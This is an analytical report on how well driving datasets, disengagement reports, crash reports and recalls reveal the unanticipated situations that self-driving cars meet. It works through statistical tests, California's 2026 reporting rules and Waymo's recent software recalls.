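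Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (October 2026) reports the best published result on the hidden test clips, 8.135. A month later, Sun, Li and colleagues' *GGDriver* (2026) reported 8.110 for a model that doesn't use a language model. The best 2025 result that Xu and colleagues discuss was 7.986.

As Seo and Joa explain, the overall score is the plain average of the 11 group scores, so a group counts the same whether cars meet it daily or once a year. None of these scores is the share of scenes handled safely. The groups differ in difficulty. Sun and colleagues' model scored 8.77 on construction and 7.85 on cyclists. A smaller model in *DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on the Spotlight scenes.

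Two simulator tests of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 show how much the choice of scenes can affect the collision rate. Seo and Joa ran the unmodified model through 300 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator and recorded 13 at-fault collisions, a rate of about 4%. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports an average collision rate of 61.1% for the same model and simulator, on scenes from long-tail categories such as cyclists and work zones. The second test probably used very few scenes, since the rates for its four categories are 33.3%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and it may also have counted collisions that were not the model's fault. Still, those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

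On CODA, the best detector in 2022 reached an average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained for. Recall fell partly because more than 90% of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the list of common classes, and some of the detectors could not report such objects. Researchers now also use a successor, CODA-LM, in which models answer questions about the images. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) tests on 1,123 of its question-and-answer pairs and lists barriers among its less frequent categories, although barriers were one of the most common objects in CODA.

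### The coupon-collector test

Samples of ordinary traffic raise a different problem, which is how to tell when a sample is large enough to contain every kind of scenario. Hauer and three co-authors proposed a test for this in 2019. It borrows from the coupon-collector problem of how long it takes to complete a set. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, set out the steps:

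1. Sort the recorded scenarios into categories, and treat each category's share of the data as its probability.
2. Add one imaginary category that the data missed. Choose a probability p for it, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Draw scenarios at random from this list until every category, including the imaginary one, has come up at least once. Note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs.
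5. If the dataset has at least that many scenarios, conclude with 95% confidence that it contains every category with a probability above p.

Roßberg and colleagues applied the test to highD. Each scenario lasted three seconds and described the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted the scenarios into at most 64, 128 or 256 categories, a limit fixed in advance. It used every available category at the first two limits and 253 at the third. The table gives the number of scenarios the test required, beside a simple formula.

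| Assumed p | 3/p | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The formula comes from the imaginary category alone. The chance that a category with probability p is absent from n independent scenarios is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so n is about 3/p. All three results in the bottom row are within 1.3% of that value, so the motorway recordings had almost no influence on them. If a developer assumed a missing category with a probability of one in a million, the test would require about three million scenarios. The test assumes this probability rather than measuring it, and the data never show whether such a category exists.

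The top row differs because step 3 also requires every known category to come up again. The training sample had 9,841 scenarios, and 29,986 is about three times that. The test would give this result if the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single scenario, and 35,773 would fit two such categories among the 253. But the dataset already contains those scenarios, and how long it takes to draw them again doesn't show whether another category is missing. About 3,000 scenarios are enough to detect a single missing category with p = 0.001, regardless of how many other categories there are.

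This probably also explains why two studies disagree. Hauer and co-authors, using artificial data with 15 and 45 categories, got 2,991 and 3,001 for p = 0.001 and concluded that the number of categories makes no difference. Roßberg and colleagues see their own result as contradicting that, but both results make sense if the artificial data had no category much rarer than p. In practice, the outcome depends on how finely the analyst sorts the scenarios. For p = 0.001, the 9,841 motorway scenarios pass as complete with 64 categories but fail with 128.

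### What the test leaves out

The 95% in the 3/p rule applies to one missing category at a time. For example, if 1,000 unknown categories each had a probability of 0.00001 per scenario, a dataset of 300,000 scenarios would meet the rule but still miss about 50 of them.

The test does not cover categories rarer than p, and these matter a great deal when the tail is heavy. In the light-tailed example from the start, where each type is half as common as the one before, types with a probability below 0.00001 account for about one encounter in 65,000. In the heavy-tailed example, with β = 0.5, they account for about one in 400. A sample of 300,000 scenarios would support the same claim about completeness in both cases.

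The network that sorts the scenarios assigns each one to the nearest existing category, so it would give an existing label even to a manoeuvre unlike any before it.

Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their sample so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third. Lane changes are much rarer in the original recordings. De Gelder and colleagues found that the two categories in which the vehicle under study changes lane made up little more than 1% of all the scenarios they counted. A probability of 0.001 in the balanced sample is therefore not a frequency on the motorway, and the test results can't be applied to real traffic until someone reverses the balancing.

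A smaller limitation is the number of simulation runs. By the test's own formula, Roßberg and colleagues needed trillions, but they stopped at 100,000, so they describe their results as approximations. The cap probably did little harm, because trillions of runs are needed only to estimate the average number of draws to within about a hundredth of a draw, and no developer needs that precision. Results from 100,000 runs should scatter somewhat around 3/p.

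### Full coverage of a chosen list

De Gelder and colleagues address a narrower question: whether the collected scenarios include everything on a list. Their list pairs ten scenario categories with 18 tags, such as "truck", "decelerating" or "rear left lane", to give 180 combinations. Coverage is 100% if every combination has at least n examples, and a combination with fewer earns partial credit. In highD, coverage is 100% for n = 10 and starts to fall once n exceeds 12, the number of examples of the rarest combination.

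A second measure, the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, came to about 75%. The remaining quarter matched no scenario on the list, often because no other vehicle was nearby. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. They also warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect while missing important details.

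Anything without a tag is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. If someone added a nineteenth tag for objects on the road and found no examples, coverage at n = 10 would drop from 100% to 94.7%, because ten of the 190 combinations would be empty, even though the recordings were just as incomplete before the change. Coverage of the existing list could be 100% even if a heavy tail consisted of thousands of situations that have no tag.

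De Gelder and colleagues follow an earlier proposal that a coverage score should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice, which is only possible with a closed list. Such a score is useful for finding gaps in a test programme, for example too few merges with a truck alongside. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness and leave measuring completeness to future research.

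### How category size changes the result

Sorting one set of recordings in several ways makes the effect of finer categories easiest to see. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) did this with simulated city traffic in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. They analysed each of their 100 five-minute simulations from every vehicle's viewpoint, which produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving.

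When the segments were sorted only by fixed features such as road type and traffic signs, the data covered every possible class after 12,233 segments. Adding the behaviour of other road users reduced coverage to 48%, with 175 classes observed. Adding weather, time of day and traffic density as well reduced it to 26%, with no examples of 3,702 classes.

A developer could truthfully report 100% or 26% coverage for the same driving. The lower figure is somewhat too low, because the total includes combinations that may be impossible. Some gaps also come from the simulator, which produced overtaking in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads. Every combination of road users missing from those roads involved overtaking.

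The 15 most common of the 175 classes held 85,120 segments, about three-quarters of the total. Schallau and colleagues call this a long-tail distribution. But its shape comes from the simulator's traffic and a finite set of classes, so it cannot be used to estimate β for real streets.

### Frequencies from customers' cars

Estimating how often rare situations occur takes far more driving than drones over a few motorway sites can record. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) outline a Mercedes-Benz research project that would use production cars. ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that this requires data from customers' own vehicles, because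 they assume that watching traffic from fixed points cannot give a representative sample.

Storage, bandwidth and privacy constraints prevent a car from sending everything it records. Reichenbächer and colleagues propose software that would first reduce each drive to a sequence of actions, with one sideways and one lengthways action for each vehicle at any moment. Simple curves would then describe the vehicles' speeds and positions. The car would transmit this summary, and analysts would use many of these summaries to estimate how often each scenario occurs. The researchers say the best way to represent the resulting distributions is still an open question.

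A system in which cars transmit summaries instead of full recordings could give good estimates of how often cut-ins or hard braking happen over very large mileages. It would be worse at capturing new situations, because the summary keeps only what its vocabulary can describe. If a car steered around a mattress, the transmitted summary would include a small sideways movement but not the mattress. To measure how often rare situations occur, the system would also need to save the original recording whenever the summary describes it poorly.

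## What disengagement reports reveal

California's disengagement reports contain both a full count of events and the mileage behind them, while most public collections of driving scenes lack at least one of these. From 2014 until April 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how far the cars drove and how often they left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Some of these exits happened because a car met a situation nobody had prepared it for, but the reports make it hard to tell them from exits with more ordinary causes.

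### How an event becomes a line in the file

Suppose a test car approaches a road worker's stop sign without slowing, and the safety driver brakes. This ends autonomous mode, but the company still has to decide whether the event is reportable. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement was reportable if the car had detected a failure of its own technology or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Switching the system off at the end of a shift was not reportable. For a driverless car, a disengagement was reportable if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the system.

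For each disengagement, the company recorded the type of road and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also described the cause in terms a non-technical person could follow, including any role played by weather, traffic, construction or a collision. It sent these records to the DMV once a year, along with each vehicle's monthly mileage.

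The second ground leaves a lot to judgement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted when the 2023 figures came out that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. A company that trains its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one with more patient drivers on the same streets. Nobody finds out, after an early takeover, whether the car would have handled the situation.

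The descriptions of causes vary too. The website techyes quotes labels from an early Waymo filing, in which "software glitches" accounted for most disengagements. Dozens more came under "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and "recklessly behaving road user". These four labels describe, respectively, a suspected source, a movement of the car, a perception error and someone else's conduct. The event with the road worker could have gone under any of the first three.

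As in any log of events, hazards that nobody notices leave no line, and neither do new situations that the car handles correctly.

### The miles that the reports leave out

The old rule covered testing with and without a driver, but not cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) confirms this exemption and lists others, including simulation, private roads and testing in other states.

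The exemption probably kept most of Waymo's driving out of the disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, including 4.192 million without a driver.

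The concept of disengagement also fits driverless cars poorly. When such a car is unsure, it can stop or ask a remote human for advice without leaving autonomous mode. A fleet could meet many new situations in this way and report no disengagements.

### The 2025 figures

The mileages and counts in the table cover December 2024 to November 2025 and come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published these DMV figures as part of a campaign against Uber's plans for robotaxis that use Nuro's technology.

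| | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to 4.7 million, which leaves at least 4.3 million of the state total. That is close to the 4.192 million driverless test miles, so the table probably covers only testing with a safety driver.

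Zoox's rate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 disengagements. If those were independent, a 95% range would run from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Nuro's rate worsened from one disengagement every 2,044 miles in 2024 to one every 646. Weaker software could explain the change, but so could a new vehicle, harder routes or more cautious drivers. Consumer Watchdog uses the reports to compare companies, although the DMV warns that they are not designed for that.

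### A model of repeated events

Since December 2017 the reports have given the date of each disengagement, so statisticians can study how the rate changes over time. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, did this for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox over the two years to November 2019. For vehicle i on day t, their model is

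λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here λᵢ(t) is the expected number of disengagements that day, xᵢ(t) is the vehicle's mileage in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the baseline rate per thousand miles. If the baseline is 0.1 and a car drives 200 miles, the expected number is 0.02. The companies reported mileage by month, so Hong and colleagues spread it evenly over the days of each month.

The baseline depends on the calendar date, which makes some sense because developers keep updating the software. It also means the fitted rate can fall while no vehicles are driving, which cannot happen with a discovery curve plotted against miles.

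Hong and colleagues tried three standard curves from software reliability. Each gives the expected total number of disengagements after t days for an imaginary car that drives 1,000 miles every day:

- **Musa–Okumoto:** (1/θ₁) × ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t). The total rises more and more slowly but has no limit.
- **Gompertz:** θ₁ × (θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃), with θ₂ and θ₃ between 0 and 1. The total levels off at θ₁(1 − θ₃).
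- **Weibull:** θ₁ × (1 − e^(−θ₂t^θ₃)). The total levels off at θ₁.

Disengagements eventually run out under the Gompertz and Weibull curves, but not under the Musa–Okumoto curve. We can't use this difference to draw conclusions about new situations, because problems recur before anyone fixes them and the totals mix new types with repeats. If developers fixed every problem the first time it appeared, each disengagement would be a new type, and the total would show how quickly new types were discovered. Logarithmic growth would then suggest a light tail, and a ceiling would suggest a finite number of problems. None of the three curves can sustain the power-law growth of a heavy tail.

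Hong and colleagues compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and a gap of less than about two is weak evidence that one curve is better than another. The table shows how far each curve's score was above the lowest of the three.

| | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
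| Waymo | 0.1 | best | 0.9 |
| Cruise | 3.9 | best | 0.9 |
| Pony AI | 1.1 | 5.8 | best |
| Zoox | best | 1.9 | 1.7 |

For Waymo, the company with the most data, a curve with a ceiling on total disengagements and a curve without one fit almost equally well, so two years of reports could not show whether its disengagements would eventually stop. Only Cruise's data favour a ceiling by a noticeable margin. Zoox's best-fitting curve reduced to a straight line, with a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles.

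A more flexible curve, with no fixed formula, scored better than all three standard curves for every company except Zoox. Hong and colleagues used it to draw a 95% band around the plausible totals, and all three standard curves stayed inside the band for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. This test is lenient for small fleets, and in simulations with few vehicles, the bands contained the true curve less than 95% of the time. Of the four companies, only Cruise had more than 200 vehicles. None of the standard curves fit Pony AI's data well. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day, so its very high starting rate of about 10 per thousand miles is based on very little driving.

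Extending Waymo's fitted Gompertz curve shows how unreliable a curve chosen to fit past data can be for long forecasts. The curve levels off at about 86 disengagements for the imaginary car, with about 60 of them in the first two years. For Waymo's 2025 test miles, spread evenly over the year, it implies about two disengagements, but Waymo reported 174. Hong and colleagues made no such forecast, and Waymo's software, vehicles and routes changed in the meantime. Still, a developer who relied on the curve's ceiling in 2019 would have expected few further disengagements.

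They also tested whether some vehicles in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others after allowing for mileage. They gave each vehicle's rate a random multiplier with an average of 1 and estimated how much the multipliers varied. The estimated variance was 0.02 for Zoox and practically zero for the other fleets, with p-values from 0.84 to 0.997. They therefore found no sign that vehicles within a fleet differed, as one would expect if they all run the same software. However, the test could easily have missed moderate differences, because Waymo's vehicles averaged only 1.8 disengagements each and Cruise's 0.5.

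### What the 2026 reanalysis changed

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) analyzes the same 479 disengagements, using files from a public repository described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025). Pan, Hong and Xie added up each company's disengagements and miles by month rather than following individual vehicles. They assumed that the number of disengagements per mile changed by a constant percentage each month.

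| | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in rate | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,099 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,303 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,439 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,686 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

The dispersion in the last column measures clustering. If disengagements occurred independently at the fitted rate, the monthly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the dispersion would be about 1. With 24 months of data, chance alone would usually keep it between 0.5 and 1.7. Cruise and Zoox fall within that range. Waymo and Pony AI fall outside it because they had far more disengagements in some months, and far fewer in others, than expected from the trend and mileage.

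Clustering makes a trend harder to establish. With a dispersion of 2, Waymo's 224 events give about as much information about its rate as 110 independent events would, and Pony AI's 43 give about as much as 14. When Pan and colleagues widened their margins of error to account for clustering, the yearly change in Waymo's rate could be anything from a 47% fall to a 13% rise, so the data do not establish an improvement. Hong and colleagues had earlier described Waymo's rate as falling, from about 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles.

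Disengagement rates still fell clearly at Cruise and Pony AI, by about 58% and 83% a year. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles in the two years, and its result is consistent with anything from a one-third drop in its rate to a near doubling.

The adjustment allows for clustering but does not explain it. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in the fleet or the mix of routes as possible causes. A single faulty software release could also add many disengagements to the file.

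Clustering also affects decisions about when a fleet is good enough. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the 2017–2019 reports, mainly Waymo's, to design tests that a fleet passes if it has no more than a set number of disengagements. The design is based on Poisson counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is five and an inadequate fleet would average ten. The fleet would pass about 7% of the time if its counts were Poisson, but about 15% of the time if they had the same average and a dispersion of 2 under a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts.

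### Why 12,100 miles and 19,234 miles do not measure novelty

Waymo averaged about 12,100 miles per disengagement in 2017–2019 and 19,234 in 2025. Its disengagement rate therefore fell 37%, from 83 to 52 per million miles. This does not necessarily mean that Waymo's cars now meet new situations 37% less often.

The years in between do not show steady progress. Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in the year to November 2020, as Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. In 2021 it had 292 disengagements, up from 21 the year before, according to another article on techyes. The article's two slightly inconsistent rates for 2021 work out to one disengagement every 7,200 or 7,900 miles. Waymo had meanwhile put more cars on the road in San Francisco and elsewhere in California. A change in where the cars drove or what the company was testing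 could produce a swing this large even if the software kept improving.

The choice of starting point also matters. Hong and colleagues' fitted rate for Waymo at the end of 2019 was already about 0.05 per thousand miles, almost the same as in 2025. This probably reflects a change in the test fleet's role rather than a lack of progress, since over those six years Waymo built a commercial service that provides more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Once routine driving moved to the deployment permit, the remaining tests with safety drivers probably involved more new software and unfamiliar streets.

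Even if the routes and drivers had stayed the same, fixing known faults could have reduced the overall disengagement rate while new situations arrived as often as before. Suppose, hypothetically, that new situations accounted for 10 of the 83 disengagements per million miles in the earlier period and 10 of the 52 in 2025. Their share of disengagements would have risen from 12% to 19%.

The set of familiar situations also changed, since a scene missing from Waymo's training data in 2018 may have been routine by 2025. The disengagement reports don't record what the system had seen before.

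### How many disengagements were new situations?

To count how many disengagements came from situations nobody anticipated, someone would have to sort them into at least four groups: new situations, faults in familiar conditions, takeovers out of caution, and repeats of a known problem. The published classifications of causes use different groups. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lv and co-authors, which concluded from the 2014–2015 reports that software issues and limitations were the most common reason for disengagements. That category would include both a program that crashes on an empty road and a program that works as designed but has never encountered a mattress in its lane.

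Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, come closer to the distinction that matters. They examined 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and described four kinds. In two of them another road user behaved unexpectedly, for example a cyclist who rushed across a junction or a car that cut in after overtaking. The third kind was casual takeovers without any failure by the car, and the fourth was failures outside the driving policy, such as an obstacle that the perception system missed. (The driving policy is the part of the software that chooses the car's movements.)

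Their method for separating these groups works much like a test for novelty, with the driving policy's own past experience as the reference set:

1. Train a prediction model on the movements of other road users that the policy has already met.
2. For each road user near the disengagement, generate 1,000 predictions of where that person or vehicle will be one second later.
3. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, mark the movement as unfamiliar.
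4. If nobody moved in an unfamiliar way before the takeover, conclude that the driving policy was not the cause.

The method correctly found nothing unfamiliar in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for casual takeovers. The figure rose to 99.7% when the method ignored anything more than 20 metres away. The method was also right in 94.7% of 600 simulated frames in which the car had failed to perceive rubbish on the road. These figures measure how often the method avoided false alarms. Zhou and colleagues give examples of correct detections but do not report how often the method catches unfamiliar behaviour.

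The paper also gives no breakdown of the 2,843 events, so it doesn't show what share were new. The method would probably undercount new situations anyway, because it looks only at movement. If a takeover involved a stationary object in the road of a kind the car had never seen, the method would attribute the takeover to perception and not count it as new.

Estimates of how often test cars meet new situations depend heavily on the share of disengagements that involved one, which is unknown. If 10% of Waymo's disengagements in 2025 involved new situations, its test cars met one that led to a takeover about every 192,000 miles. If the share was 50%, they met one about every 38,000 miles. Both percentages are invented, but nothing in the reports rules out either. Neither mileage figure counts new situations that the cars handled without a takeover.

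A company could work out what share of its disengagements involved situations it had not met before by comparing each one with its earlier logs. Outsiders have only one or two sentences of description per event, and a phrase such as "perception discrepancy" is too vague to compare with other events.

### What replaced disengagement reports

On 28 April 2026, California dropped the requirement to report disengagements. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explains an earlier draft of the new rules, records the companies' argument that disengagements no longer measured safety well and that comparing their collision rates with those of human drivers was a more direct measure. The DMV accepted this argument and introduced other reports. The table combines the definitions in the California State Assembly's paper with the permit types in the California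 DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Report | What companies must report | Who files it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; deployed cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it | Driverless tests; deployed driverless cars |
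| Braking event | The car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | All tests, but not deployed cars |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | All tests and deployed cars |

Companies must also report collisions and any notices that police issue for traffic violations.

The system-failure report is the closest to the old one but may be worse at capturing novelty. It depends on a malfunction, whereas triggering conditions cause trouble even when every part works as built. If the safety driver takes over because the car has misread a worker's sign, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition also covers driving that is "degraded or inhibited", which might bring such cases back in. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* keeps the term, so what gets reported depends a lot on how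 companies interpret it. The draft asked for a plain-language description of the cause, under headings such as software, other road users, weather and construction. None of those headings shows whether the company had met the situation before.

Immobilisation reports fill the largest gap because they cover commercial driverless service. Their criterion, that a car is stuck in a lane until a person moves it, is also clearer than a driver's sense of danger. The company must report how long the car was stopped, what people tried before someone drove it, and whether several of its cars were immobilised at once. The last item would help analysts recognise clusters with a common cause. For example, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, and an analyst should treat those stops as one unusual situation.

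The definition leaves out any stop that ends without a person driving or retrieving the car. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, so many of those stops might not have counted. A stop would not count either if the car started moving again after advice from a remote assistant. The reports will therefore cover surprises that leave a car stuck until someone drives or retrieves it, but miss most of those that only delay it. The Assembly's list of required details also omits the cause of the stop.

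Braking reports are the most promising for counting types of situation. The reporting threshold is a physical measurement, which leaves companies little room for judgement. Each report must also name the type of object the car perceived as the reason for braking. Outsiders could combine these reports with the mileage reports to plot a rough discovery curve of distinct triggers, and could use the triggers that appear only once to estimate the unseen mass. But broad labels could hide differences between situations, since "vehicle" could cover both a taxi and a runaway trailer.

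Much of this braking will be a correct response to something common, such as a car cutting in. The rule also excludes streets with limits below 35 mph, where many encounters with pedestrians and roadworks happen. An earlier draft would have required companies applying for a driverless permit to describe all the factors behind each braking event and what they had done about them. The DMV removed this requirement after companies objected to the work involved. Those descriptions would have been the best public evidence on unanticipated situations in any of the new reports.

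For now, immobilisation reports seem to be the better guide to how often surprises stop driverless cars, while braking reports seem to show better how varied the triggers are. Both would be much more useful if they included a field for whether the company had logged the same kind of situation before.

Monthly filings began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports, which cover deployed cars, were due by 30 September. Only a few months of data could exist by early December, far too little to estimate a tail exponent. The old series probably ends with November 2025, because the next annual report would not have been due until January 2027. Researchers cannot join the two series because none of the new reports cover the same events as the old one.

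## What incident databases and recalls reveal

Three other public records cover the whole United States: federal crash reports, federal recall filings and the AI Incident Database. They describe failures in more detail than a disengagement report usually did, and they include cars in commercial service. None of them includes miles driven, so they are better evidence of what kinds of failure happen than of how often failures happen.

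### Who reports, and what they leave out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report a self-driving car's crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle has to be towed. Companies must report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so a light bump from the car behind can go unreported.

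The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, and fines can reach $27,874 a day, so the record of serious crashes is probably fairly complete. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything generates no report. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. The last two would help most in judging whether the situation was unfamiliar.

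Comparisons over time also need care. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 amendment significantly eased some of the reporting duties, so a drop in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rules. NHTSA also says on its crash-data page that companies had sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems as self-driving systems, and vice versa.

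A manufacturer files a recall when it decides that its product has a safety defect. The filing describes the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. It also gives the number of vehicles involved and the percentage that have the defect. When a whole fleet runs the same software, that percentage is 100 and the number of vehicles is the size of the fleet. Neither figure shows how often the defect causes trouble. Companies can also use routine software updates to fix weaknesses without declaring a defect, and no recall filing records those fixes.

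The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of all kinds. Zheng and colleagues note that it draws mainly on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists find interesting. Journalists will report the first robotaxi to enter a flooded street but may not report the tenth. If so, too many types of incident appear in the database only once, and a Good–Turing estimate based on it would exaggerate how much remains undiscovered.

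### Why a list of incidents gives no rates

The first federal investigation of robotaxis and school buses shows how misleading a count of known incidents can be. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, the only incident it listed. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

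It was right. Waymo later listed 12 citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. The software responsible reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the single incident known on 17 October would have suggested a rate of about one per nine million miles since then.

Even the higher figure uses a poor denominator, because most of those miles were driven nowhere near a stopped school bus. The chance of failure per encounter depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, which is unknown. A list of incidents can establish that a type of failure exists, but without a count of encounters it can't show whether the situation is common and the system nearly always handles it, or rare and the system nearly always gets it wrong.

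### Failure types since mid-2025

The table lists failures from recalls and federal investigations of Waymo, the company whose mileage NHTSA published. Other companies, including Zoox, have also recalled their driving software. The estimates in the last column assume two million miles a week throughout and are probably too low for 2026, because the fleet grew.

| First known event | Failure | Cause or circumstances | Fleet miles by then |
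|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Passes a stopped school bus | The car concluded that it was in the bus's way | 120 million |
| 23 January 2026 | Strikes a child near a school | Under investigation | 150 million |
| 11 April 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | Missed closure signs; wrong priorities among hazards | 180 million |
| 20 April 2026 | Enters a flooded lane on a faster road | Detected the water and slowed but did not stop | 180 million |
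| October 2026 | Drives in closed freeway lanes | Did not recognise or avoid the closure | 230 million |
| By 6 November 2026 | Mishandles manual traffic control | Lost sight of the officer directing traffic | 240 million |

The collision with the child is the subject of an investigation, not a recall. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency about the collision the same day and filed its crash report five days later.

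The flooding recall came from a single event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo decided on a recall four days later. When it filed in May, it had no final remedy and was keeping its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

Closed freeway lanes led to two Waymo recalls. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April, and that seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June, but its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On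 The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Within days, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide.

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

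Much of this list would not appear in crash reports. Waymo says neither the school-bus behaviour covered by its December 2025 recall nor the closed-lane events of late 2026 caused a collision.

### Are new types becoming rarer?

Waymo had also recalled its software three times before July 2025, over a pickup truck under tow (February 2024), a utility pole (June 2024), and gates and chains across the roadway (May 2025). These earlier recalls allow a rough comparison between the first 100 million miles and the miles since, which total at least 140 million at NHTSA's figure of two million a week. Because the fleet has grown, the next table also shows the result for twice that distance. The table leaves out the child's case because nobody has yet established a defect.

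| How types are drawn | First 100 million miles | Since then | Change in new types per mile, if 140 million miles since | If 280 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly | 1 | 3 | up 114% | up 7% |
| By subject of recall | 3 | 4 | down 5% | down 52% |
| By mechanism | 4 | 7 | up 25% | down 38% |

The broad scheme classes all three early recalls as misjudged obstacles and groups the later ones into school buses, floods and temporary traffic control. The subject-based scheme combines the two closed-lane recalls. The finest scheme separates gates from chains, missed closure signs from cones, and two ways of passing a school bus. It also adds a moving police roadblock on a freeway, which one Waymo car tried to overtake on the shoulder.

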